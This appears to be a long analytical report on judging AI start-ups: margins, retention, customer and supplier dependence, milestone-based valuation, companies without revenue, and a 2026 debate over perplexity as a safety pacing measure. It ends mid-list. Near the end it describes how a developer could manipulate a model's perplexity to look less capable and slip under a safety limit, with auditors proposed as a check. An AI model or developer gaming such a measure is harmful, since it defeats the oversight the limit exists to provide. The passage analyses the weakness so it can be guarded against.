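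Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied 20 fast-growing AI start-ups for Bessemer in *The State of AI 2025*. The ten "Supernovas", the faster-growing tier, had an average gross margin of 25 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the slower "Shooting Stars". According to a footnote in the slides by Dholakia and colleagues, Supernovas' margins are often negative. Bessemer had already put more than $1 billion into AI start-ups, so it had little reason to make their margins look worse than they were.

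Low margins don't immediately cancel the advantage of such fast growth. In their second year, Supernovas average $125 million of ARR, which leaves about $31 million of gross profit at a 25 percent gross margin. Shooting Stars average $12 million, which leaves about $7 million at 60 percent. Supernovas also have $1.13 million of ARR per employee, compared with $164,000 for Shooting Stars, so even their gross profit per employee is nearly three times as high. If their customers stay, Supernovas are better businesses despite their margins. Bennett and colleagues doubt they will, because such rapid adoption often means that switching is easy or that buyers are curious about something new.

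Broader surveys give higher margins. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Their self-reported gross margin on those products averaged 45 percent in 2025, and they projected 53 percent for 2026 and 59 percent for 2027. ICONIQ has invested in some of the companies.

Margins are lower for companies that build applications on top of AI models, a group that includes many of the best-known start-ups. In ICONIQ's previous survey, from December 2025, these companies reported margins of 33 percent for 2024 and 38 percent for 2025, and expected 45 percent in 2026, according to Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026).

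The margins of model makers are harder to pin down, because they use computing both to answer customers and to train their next models. Sacra's calculations imply that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the third, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, uses a much more flattering margin of 85 percent, which is possible only if it leaves out a large part of the computing bill, presumably including training. Excluding training is fair for judging whether each answer makes money. But a model maker that stopped training would soon have an outdated product, so an estimate of durable value has to include training costs.

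### Whether customers stay

Businesses have bought many AI products with trial budgets. Osherov, an investor at Entrée Capital, writes in *Chasing ARR in a New AI World* that a start-up's first few million dollars of ARR now often come from trials with monthly payments, exit clauses and little connection to the customer's other systems. These customers can leave almost as easily as they signed up. State of AI points out that when customers pay by usage, revenue can halve in a month even if none of them cancels.

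The most detailed retention figures come from Poyar, whose dataset covers about 200 AI companies, 2,700 ordinary business software companies and 600 ordinary consumer software companies. He measured retention only at those with at least $250,000 of ARR. In 2025, the median AI company had gross retention of 40 percent a year and net retention of 48 percent. Median net retention was 82 percent for business software and 49 percent for consumer software. Losing a little over 7 percent of revenue each month may not sound alarming in a monthly report, but it results in annual gross retention of 40 percent.

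Retention depended heavily on what the AI product cost:

| Price of the AI product per month | Gross retention | Net retention |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% |
| $50–$249 | 45% | 61% |
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% |

The most expensive AI products kept revenue about as well as ordinary business software did. The gap in retention between them and cheaper AI products probably has more to do with the buyers than with AI. Somebody who pays $20 out of curiosity can cancel in a minute, while a company that has connected a product to its billing system and trained its staff has a good reason to stay.

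Median gross retention also improved quickly, from 27 percent in January 2025 to 40 percent in September. Poyar suspects that many customers who were merely curious had left by then and that those who remained were more serious. ChartMogul, which published his study, sells software for tracking subscriptions, so it benefits when companies worry about losing subscribers. Even the improved figure is slightly worse than the 50 percent assumed for company B.

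Other surveys are more favourable. SuccessCOACHING's *AI & Pricing* reports gross retention of 87 percent and net retention of 100 percent at AI companies. Those figures cover only 36 companies, however, including some that SuccessCOACHING classifies as "AI-enabled" rather than built around AI. Such companies may well have kept customers they won with older products.

Ordinary software is losing customers faster too. Median gross retention fell from 88 to 84 percent in a 2026 survey by the research firm Benchmarkit, according to The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%*. At the 75th percentile, it fell from 95 to 91 percent. The software vendor Ambassador says the survey covered 342 companies, including both AI companies and ordinary software firms that sell to businesses. A company at the median must now replace 16 percent of its revenue each year instead of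 12 percent, which is a third more.

### Dependence on a few customers

High retention is less reassuring when a few customers supply most of the revenue, because one customer's decision can remove a large part of it. Mercor, whose experts write and grade material for training AI models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

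Mercor has already lost one customer of this size. Meta stopped working with it after a data breach in the spring (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor kept growing, and by June its annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. This is decent evidence that Mercor can survive losing one big customer while the others are spending more, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a year in which several cut back together. Such a year is quite possible because these customers are in the same industry and compete for the same investors' money.

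Mercor also pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive describes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The valuation was 10 times June's annualised revenue, compared with an average of 57 times revenue on the AI 100. But only about $660 million of that annualised revenue was gross profit, so the valuation was about 30 times gross profit. A software company with an 80 percent gross margin, also valued at 10 times revenue, would be valued at only 12.5 times gross profit.

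Mercor plans to become less dependent on model makers by helping other businesses test and train their own AI systems. It expects model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and its gross margin to reach 56 percent by then, according to 茄子. If model makers accounted for 91 percent of June's revenue rate and keep spending at that rate, other customers would have to increase their spending from about $180 million a year to more than $3.6 billion, or twentyfold, for that forecast to hold. If model makers spend more, other customers' spending will have to grow even faster.

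There are some signs that Mercor is widening its customer base. Foody writes that big technology firms and Fortune 500 companies are adopting its services, and Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia. But the customers it hopes to win there include Chinese model developers, and selling to them would spread its revenue over more customers without reducing its dependence on model makers.

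Anthropic's revenue appears less concentrated. By Sacra's figures, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 30, 2026. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Losing a hundred customers of that average size would reduce Anthropic's revenue by less than 1 percent, though a few accounts could be much larger than the average.

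### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Supplier dependence is a particular problem for start-ups that build on other companies' models. The supplier can raise its prices or launch a competing product that it can run at cost.

The AI coding tool Cursor ended up competing with its supplier, Anthropic, despite being a very large customer. *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍, 2026) cites an employee's estimate that Cursor once accounted for 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then released its own coding tool, Claude Code. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

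Cursor responded by developing its own models from an openly available Chinese one. That helped its margins, but 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* argues that it still depends on the model makers. Start-ups can reduce this risk by buying from several suppliers, and most do. ICONIQ found that companies use about 3.3 models on average.

Model makers in turn buy from cloud and chip companies. Battery Ventures (2025) puts gross margins on AI chips at about 75 percent, which means much of the industry's profit goes to companies several steps from the final customer. Kahn warns that Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for computing for years ahead, which could squeeze its margins if demand slows. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, about ten times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October.

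Fixed commitments magnify the effect of a slowdown on profit. For example, a company with $100 million of revenue and a commitment to buy $60 million of computing, its only direct cost, would have a gross margin of 40 percent. If revenue fell by a fifth, the computing bill would stay the same and gross profit would fall by half, from $40 million to $20 million. Reserving too little computing is also risky, because a company may have to turn customers away or pay for expensive short-term computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

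### Growth bought with investors' money

Bain notes that the new AI rivals of established software companies often fund themselves with investors' money rather than cash from their own operations. A company funded this way can sell below cost for as long as it can raise another round.

Warp's *The problem with hypergrowth AI startups* describes a hypothetical start-up that takes in $100 million in revenue and pays $90 million of it to the companies whose models it uses, leaving a gross profit of $10 million. If the start-up cuts its prices by 10 percent and sells twice as much, its revenue and its bill from suppliers both rise to $180 million, and its gross profit disappears. Valued at 10 times revenue, it would still go from being worth $1 billion to $1.8 billion.

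Warp suggests valuing such a company by what it keeps after paying for models. It also proposes a useful test, asking what customers would pay the company if they brought their own contracts with model makers. The reseller's revenue would fall from $100 million to perhaps $10 million, but its gross profit might not change. Warp sells a coding product that competes with some of these resellers, and it says it is moving away from reselling. The arithmetic is correct regardless of Warp's interests, though the $90 million in model costs is an illustration, not a measured average.

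Free credits, which let a customer use a product without paying, can distort a start-up's figures. A start-up that hands them out will see heavy use that may stop when the credits run out. One that receives them from a cloud provider will seem to have lower costs than it does. Suppose it has $10 million of revenue and uses $6 million of computing, of which credits cover $4 million. Its gross margin is 80 percent until the credits expire, and 40 percent afterwards.

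When a supplier invests in its own customer, the money can also return to the supplier as revenue. In April 2026, Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, committed up to $25 billion more, $5 billion of it immediately. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Fortune (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's other backers, and all three sell computing power or chips.

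If Anthropic used Amazon's investment to pay Amazon's bills, Amazon would be reporting its own money as sales. That would resemble the dot-com barter deals, except that Anthropic gets computing it can use. Even if Amazon eventually invests the full $33 billion, that would cover at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

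An investor in Anthropic should worry more about what Amazon and Google buy from the company, which they partly own, than about what it pays them. In June 2026, before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's net retention at 140 percent or more, a rate that would roughly double existing customers' spending in two years. It warned that it would lower its rating of Anthropic's revenue if the figure excluding Google and Amazon fell below 120 percent. Excluding such purchases is a sensible check for any start-up whose investors are also its customers, because even if genuine, they are weaker evidence that outsiders want the product.

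### Will falling computing costs repair the margins?

Founders with low margins often reply that computing gets cheaper every year, and it does. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. A million tokens (the word fragments that models process) from a GPT-3-level model cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024.

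Falling computing prices can repair a start-up's margin only if its own prices fall more slowly than its costs and its customers don't start using much more computing for the same money. ICONIQ's figures give a rough idea of how far companies meet those conditions. A company with a 45 percent margin spends $55 of every $100 in revenue on direct costs. If all of that went on computing, and the price of computing fell by nine-tenths in a year with nothing else changing, the margin would rise to 94.5 percent. The companies ICONIQ surveyed expected their margins to rise from 45 to 53 percent.

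Direct costs include more than computing, which explains some of the difference. But most of the saving seems to be offset by more expensive uses of computing. Customers want the newest models, which cost far more than older models at GPT-3's level. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also use more computing than a single question and answer. One company in ICONIQ's report budgeted 10 cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost passed $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected their own work.

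Resellers also lose part of the saving to competition. Warp argues that cheaper models will force them to cut their prices, because a rival can offer much the same product for less. Contracts can have the same effect. According to SaaStr (2026), 84 percent of companies that charge by usage pass at least some of their computing costs on to customers. This protects a company's margin when customers use more, but it may also pass the saving to customers when computing gets cheaper.

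The reply works best for a product that does a fixed job well enough with an older model and charges for the result. A company that sorts insurance claims at $1 each keeps what it saves on computing if the claims don't get harder and no rival undercuts it. Two-thirds of the companies ICONIQ surveyed said their costs per query had improved, so cheaper computing is helping, but much less than you would expect from the fall in prices.

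### Can companies raise their prices later?

Another common plan is to win customers at a low price and charge more once they depend on the product. A company that charges $100 at a 25 percent margin would have to charge $187.50 to reach a 60 percent margin without reducing its costs.

Raising the price can be profitable even if most customers refuse to pay it. At the old price the company earns $25 of gross profit from each customer, and at the new one $112.50. It could lose 77 percent of its customers and earn slightly more gross profit than before, but its revenue would fall by 57 percent. A company whose next funding round depends on its growth rate may therefore be unable to make a change that would make it more profitable.

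Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reports that Cursor's price increases in 2026 led business customers to switch to Anthropic's rival product. Some companies left both for free, openly available software that does the same work around a model, and cut their bills by up to 97 percent. Customers may be especially hard to keep in the market for coding tools, since they are programmers who can easily set up an alternative.

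Many business customers have also started to question their spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes corporate "sticker shock" and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. That was in June, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly for months afterwards. Total spending can grow quickly even while customers complain about cost, but the complaints make it harder for any one supplier to raise prices.

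SaaStr attributes the recent improvement in margins to cheaper computing, better choice of models for each task and larger scale, rather than to pricing power. To raise prices, a company needs customers who would find it expensive or risky to leave, and Poyar's data suggest that AI companies selling costly products to businesses have more such customers. Companies selling $20 subscriptions mostly lack them. Their gross retention is 23 percent, so most of the customers they attracted with a low price will be gone before the price goes up.

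### Can early losses buy a lasting lead?

The most ambitious defence of unprofitable growth is that the first company to become large will keep its customers for many years. Walker at Carta writes that many investors believe AI has reopened mature software markets to new companies. If they are right, spending heavily now could be the cheapest way to win a market before it closes again.

Whether the company recovers its early losses then depends on how long the new customers stay. Suppose it loses $30 million to win customers who pay $40 million a year. At company B's 25 percent margin and 50 percent retention, these customers eventually bring in $20 million of gross profit, leaving the company with a $10 million loss. If it can later earn a 60 percent margin and keep 90 percent of revenue each year, the same customers, won at the same early loss, are worth about $240 million before discounting.

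A large company can keep its customers if its product becomes more useful as more people join, if customers would lose years of stored work by leaving, or if it can serve them far more cheaply than a small company can. Its rivals must also be unable to match its low prices. If two well-funded companies both sell below cost, customers can switch to whichever is cheaper each month, and both companies may lose their money.

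Many AI companies don't meet these conditions yet. Bennett and colleagues write that promising areas attract two to three times as many rivals as in earlier years. The average company in ICONIQ's survey uses 3.3 models, which makes any one of them easier to replace. Bennett and colleagues also say that AI can move a company's records to a new system in a day, which helps start-ups take customers from older software firms. The same tools should help newer start-ups take those customers from them.

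There are plausible exceptions. Bennett and colleagues expect memory to create lock-in, because an assistant that has learned a company's code, customers and habits is hard to replace. But in 2025 they still described lasting memory across sessions as an unsolved problem. Products that have become part of a hospital's or bank's daily work may already be similarly hard to replace.

Nicolas accepts that models have little lock-in but argues that this doesn't matter much, because a model maker can earn large profits by staying ahead of its rivals even if customers are free to leave. Anthropic's revenue fits that argument so far, since its customers can leave at any time. But a company that relies on staying ahead has to keep paying for better models, while a company with locked-in customers can cut its spending once it has won them. An investor who expects a company to profit by staying ahead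 should therefore count the cost of training as a permanent expense, even after the company has grown large.

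## What counts as progress in an AI company

A model maker can spend billions of dollars training a model months before anyone pays to use it. During that time, its revenue can't show whether the training is going well. An investor who wants to know needs a progress measure, which is evidence other than sales that a company has come closer to what would make it valuable. This evidence may concern what the company knows about its customers, how well its product works, or whether it has reached a point that justifies the next investment.

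Evidence of progress is useful only if the company could fail to produce it. For example, a company could predict that by June its model will process 95 of 100 typical insurance claims without correction. If somebody picks the claims in advance and checks the results, this prediction can turn out to be false, unlike a general statement such as "We are improving the model."

### What a company has learned about its customers

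In *The Lean Startup* (2011), the American entrepreneur Eric Ries describes spending about six months on software for IMVU, a company whose users chat through animated characters. He made it work with existing messaging services because the founders assumed people would want to use it with friends they already had. Customers wouldn't even download it. Ries realised he could have learned as much by offering the download on a web page before writing any software.

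Eric Ries measures a start-up's progress by "validated learning". A team states a belief about its customers and tests it against what they do, and the result counts as progress even if revenue is tiny. He tracks this with "innovation accounting". The company first uses a simple version of the product to measure its current figures, then makes changes meant to move them towards what its business plan requires. After enough attempts, it decides whether to continue or change the plan.

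"Vanity metrics" are figures that look good but don't help anyone make a decision. A common example is the total number of people who have signed up, which can't fall. IMVU's totals kept growing, but when Ries grouped customers by when they joined, the share who paid stayed at about 1 percent for months, despite improvements to the product.

Revenue can be a vanity metric too. Suppose a start-up sells insurers an AI agent that processes claims. Each insurer pays for a short trial before deciding whether to sign up at full price.

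| Trials started in | New trials | Total trials so far | Insurers that signed up at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10 | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Second quarter | 20 | 30 | 6 (30%) |
| Third quarter | 40 | 70 | 8 (20%) |

Trial revenue doubles every quarter and the number of full-price customers keeps rising, but each group of insurers is less likely to sign up at full price than the one before. The start-up may have run out of the most interested insurers, which would also be worth knowing. For a proper test, the founders could predict that at least 8 of the next 20 trial customers will sign up.

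Such tests are unreliable with small samples. If the true sign-up rate is 30 percent, at least 8 of 20 insurers will sign up about 23 percent of the time by chance. With 200 trials and a target of 80, this would almost never happen, but few young companies have 200 business customers to test.

### Whether the product works better

AI companies often report technical progress as scores on public tests, which become less useful as models improve. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 percent when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

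An insurer cares about how well the agent handles claims, so a better measure for the start-up would be how many of 1,000 past claims the agent settles correctly, using claims that a customer chose and the developers never saw. If the target is 95 percent and the agent settles 91 percent correctly, the start-up has missed the target, however well the underlying model does in exams.

Even on the right task, an agent can have a high average accuracy and still be unreliable. Suppose two agents each settle 90 percent of insurance claims correctly. One always fails on the same tenth, such as claims with handwritten forms, so the insurer can send those to its staff. The other fails at random, so if it processes a claim eight times, the chance that it gets all eight right is only 43 percent (0.9 to the power of 8). Running each test claim several times would show the difference. A start-up could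 promise that its agent will get 90 percent of claims right on all eight tries, a target the second agent would miss by a wide margin.

The cost per completed task combines quality and price. In the next example, it costs the insurer $8 to have staff correct each claim that the agent gets wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per claim | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Share of claims that need correction | 20% | 5% |
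| Average correction cost per claim | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Cost per completed claim | $2.10 | $1.40 |

If the start-up charges $2 a claim, the new model cuts its gross margin from 75 percent to 50 percent, so the change looks like a mistake in its accounts. But the insurer's total cost per claim, including corrections, falls from $3.60 to $2.40. The start-up could raise its price to $2.50, earn as much per claim as before, and still save the insurer 70 cents a claim. By this measure, the new model is progress only if it lowers the cost per completed claim on the same mix of claims. The mix matters because switching to easier claims would also lower the cost.

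### Milestones that release the next investment

Investors can also use staged financing, in which they promise a sum but pay it in parts, or tranches, as the company reaches agreed milestones. Ordinary funding rounds have a similar effect, except that investors usually decide what counts as enough progress when the company asks for more money.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of producing a company worth $30 million, and otherwise produces nothing. An investor who pays everything at the start loses $1 million on average (0.3 × 30 − 10). Now suppose the first $2 million pays for a test that reveals whether the project will work, and the investor pays the other $8 million only if it passes. The investor now gains $4.6 million on average (0.3 × (30 − 8) − 2). The project is no more likely to succeed, but the investor avoids spending $8 million in the 70 percent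 of cases where it fails. Economists call this right to continue or stop a real option.

The option is worth little if the test is too easy. If four-fifths of the doomed projects also pass, the investor pays the second tranche 86 percent of the time, and the average gain shrinks from $4.6 million to $120,000. A demonstration that the founders can rehearse may be too easy. A requirement that two insurers sign full-price contracts within six months is harder to meet by accident, and everyone will know if the company misses it.

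### A valuation built from milestones

Kurz and colleagues use milestones to value AI companies. They multiply the value of reaching each milestone by the probability of reaching it, discount the result to today, and add up the milestones:

V_AI = Σ pₛVₛ/(1 + rₛ)^Tₛ − I₀

For milestone s, pₛ is the probability that the company reaches it, Vₛ is its value if the company does, rₛ is the discount rate and Tₛ is the time in years. I₀ is the investment committed at the start. Kurz and colleagues then add the value of any existing business.

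The paper applies the method to one company, an anonymous Swiss start-up building software that trades energy in several markets at once. The company had no revenue history and was seeking CHF 15 million at a pre-money valuation of CHF 100 million. Investors would release CHF 13.5 million of this only if two pilot customers had signed paid contracts by month six. Amounts in the table are in millions of Swiss francs.

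| Milestone | Due after | Probability | Value if reached | Discount rate | Contribution today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable system, two pilots being set up | 3 months | 82% | 13.9 | 15% | 11.0 |
| Two paying pilot customers | 6 months | 67% | 34.9 | 20% | 21.4 |
| ARR of CHF 400,000 | 12 months | 52% | 79.3 | 25% | 33.0 |
| At least ten customers, own model in use | 24 months | 38% | 198.5 | 30% | 44.6 |

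The last contribution, for example, is 0.38 × 198.5/1.3². The four contributions add up to CHF 110 million. Subtracting the CHF 15 million investment and adding CHF 5 million for the team and its intellectual property gives CHF 100 million.

Lowering or raising every probability by ten percentage points gives a valuation range of CHF 77 million to CHF 123 million. Kurz and colleagues write that the last milestone accounts for more than 60 percent of that range, but by their figures it accounts for about 52 percent (CHF 11.7 million of the 22.5 million on either side of the central value). It is still by far the most important of the four milestones. Without it, the company would be worth about CHF 55 million.

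This makes the source of a disagreement easier to find. Two investors who use different growth rates in a forecast may not know why they disagree, but with this approach they might find that one of them thinks the company is much more likely to win ten customers.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the method. Experts compare the milestones on criteria such as technical feasibility and access to data, and the method gives less weight to experts with a financial interest in the company. Kurz and colleagues then convert the resulting scores into probabilities using reference rates, which they call illustrative because nobody has good records of how often AI companies reach such milestones.

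The figures for the Swiss company look optimistic. If it has a 52 percent chance of reaching the third milestone and a 38 percent chance of reaching the fourth, then its chance of getting from the third to the fourth is 73 percent, which is high for a company that had yet to develop a central part of its software. The valuation also depends heavily on what the percentages mean. If each were the chance of reaching a milestone after reaching the one before it, the company would have only an 11 percent chance of reaching the last, and the same formula would value it at about CHF 49 million.

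Another risk is double counting. Each milestone's value includes the later opportunities it opens up, and some of those may appear again in the next milestone's value. Kurz and colleagues tell valuers to assign each benefit to a single milestone, which requires further judgement.

The result matches the company's asking price exactly. Kurz and colleagues take this as a sign of internal consistency, but the inputs came from the company's own plan, which also produced the asking price. They acknowledge that one company can show only that the method is coherent, not that its valuations are accurate. To test accuracy, they would have to value many companies and compare the results with later sale prices.

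The method still uses revenue, since the third milestone is a revenue target. A valuation of CHF 100 million is 250 times that target.

### Companies priced without revenue

Investors sometimes value a company that sells nothing at billions of dollars. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build safe AI that is far more capable than people, without releasing other products first. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), its first investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 SSI was valued at $32 billion and still had no product or revenue. That was still the latest public valuation in early December. LinkedIn listed 33 people as working there, which puts the valuation at nearly $1 billion per person.

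In July, the chip company Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, according to a person briefed on the deal (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). The companies did not disclose the terms, so the price per share is unknown. SSI said its research had become "worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

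Nvidia said it made the deal after getting close access to SSI's secret research. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also praised Sutskever's earlier discoveries, starting with AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system that helped start the current AI boom. According to 智东西, the *Wall Street Journal* attributed SSI's earlier valuation of about $30 billion to the company's outstanding reputation.

A scientist's reputation is also a proxy for progress. Investors can see what a scientist has already discovered, but they usually can't tell whether the current research is good. Sutskever's record is among the strongest in AI, and someone who has made several major discoveries may well make another. But a reputation can stay high for years while a project fails, particularly if the project is secret.

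Nvidia's inspection is better evidence because Nvidia saw some of the work, but the company also had a commercial motive. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) points out that SSI had mainly used Google's chips and that the deal moves it to Nvidia's. The plan for ten times more computing power isn't a good milestone, because SSI could reach it by spending the money even if the research led nowhere.

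Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was similar at first. It announced itself in February 2025 in a blog post that revealed little about its approach. The Information remarked at the time that investors in such companies must be considering more than revenue projections. In July 2025, still without a product, Thinking Machines raised money at a valuation of $12 billion. That figure is too old to be a good guide to the company's value in late 2026, but it shows how much investors would pay before any sales. Nvidia's later deal with the company also combined money and computing power, according to 余.

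Investors therefore use proxies other than growth. Those who do without growth may rely on the founders' reputation rather than on milestones or technical tests. That fits the survey in which venture investors ranked the management team above everything else. Relying on reputation does little to help an unknown founder with a promising technical result.

### How OpenAI judged itself in 2023

Sutskever had argued for putting technical progress first while he was still at OpenAI. When an interviewer in Stanford eCorner's *How OpenAI Measures Progress* (2023) asked how the company judged its success, he said the main indicator was to "do a good job of the technology". He wanted to know whether OpenAI was doing good research, understood its systems better, could train and control them better, and was carrying out its research and safety plans well, and he mentioned the product after that.

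Those were sensible questions for a chief scientist, but an investor could hardly have checked the answers. Sutskever didn't attach a number or a deadline to any of them, and one was how happy the company was with its own work. He was describing his priorities in April 2023, which are weak evidence of how OpenAI raises money now.

### Private, selective and hard to compare

Companies have good reasons to keep technical progress secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither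 its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

If specialists with that much access can't agree on a clear interpretation, a venture investor with a few days to decide will probably do worse. A large investor such as Nvidia can sometimes negotiate a closer look, but everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes.

Some companies are starting to publish more about how they work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. These measures are meant to inform the public about the speed and safety of AI development, and they might interest investors too. But a company can automate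 most of its research without making anything that customers want.

A company that chooses which measures to publish can wait until it has seen the results. Suppose it has made no progress but tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 10 percent chance of looking impressive by luck. At least one will look impressive 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the company can put that one in its presentation. An investor can prevent this by agreeing on the measure with the company before the work starts.

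Comparing companies is even harder. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many tests into one score for each model. Anthropic's own version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Two companies could therefore mean different things by a "capabilities index" score, just as two start-ups can mean different things by "ARR".

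### The dispute over perplexity

These problems came up in a debate in November and December 2026 about one of the best technical measures available. The debate was about limiting AI development for safety, but an investor using the measure would face similar difficulties.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −log p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text, and lower is better. OpenAI reported log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then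 47 percent.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and help set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but considered shared standards more urgent.

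In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with the company's own figures. He calls the measure an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and main stage in which it learns from text. It has stayed useful for this longer than many public tests, which models eventually solve.

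However, as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. An investor who looked only at the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

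The choice of text also matters. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed private collection of its own code. On that collection, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Rivals can't test their models on the same code. A model might also do well on it because its training included a lot of similar code, which wouldn't necessarily make it better at other work, such as settling insurance claims.

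A company can also manipulate its model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. This trick makes a model look worse than it is, which would help a company avoid a safety limit. A company raising money would want its model to look better, so it would be more tempted to train on text that resembles the test.

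Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training methods and data to catch such tricks. They still favour the proposal, partly because they expect people to notice blatant cheating and improve the rules. An investor could use auditors the same way, at least in a deal large enough to justify the cost and the disclosure of secrets.

### When revenue shows technical progress

The difficulty of checking these technical measures is a good argument for returning to revenue. Most start-ups slow down after their first successful product. A company that keeps growing very fast with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has probably released a series of better products and persuaded customers to pay for each one, which is harder than passing most internal tests.

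Sustained growth can be stronger evidence of technical progress than one fast year. Suppose a year of fast growth is twice as likely for a company that is making real technical progress as for one that isn't, and an investor initially considers both equally likely. One fast year raises the probability of progress to 67 percent, and three raise it to 89 percent if each year is separate evidence. But if the company grew in all three years because it charged less than its costs, the second and third years add almost no evidence.

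Growth is the strongest evidence of progress when customers can easily leave, pay more than it costs to serve them, and use the product for work that earlier versions could not do. It is much weaker evidence when the whole market is growing at the same rate, or when the company has just hired more salespeople or entered another country. Growth is also harder to interpret when a start-up builds on another company's model, because its sales may double after the supplier makes a technical advance, and its rivals can usually buy the same model.

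Anthropic meets the conditions fairly well. Its customers are free to leave, yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, with a positive adjusted operating margin. That would be hard to explain unless its product had become more useful. If Mowshowitz is right about why growth then slowed, Anthropic's revenue quite closely followed the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. A company can make technical progress and still lose sales because a competitor has made more.

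A company may also need years of research before it has anything to sell. SSI's revenue would be zero whether its research was close to a breakthrough or had failed completely.

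## The argument that rewarding growth crowds out progress

SSI can do research without selling anything because its investors accepted that from the start. Most AI companies have to show growth when they next raise money. Critics say this causes crowding out, meaning that stronger rewards for growth lead companies to put less effort into progress. The argument has four premises:

1. Founders pursue what investors reward.
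2. Time, staff and computing power are limited.
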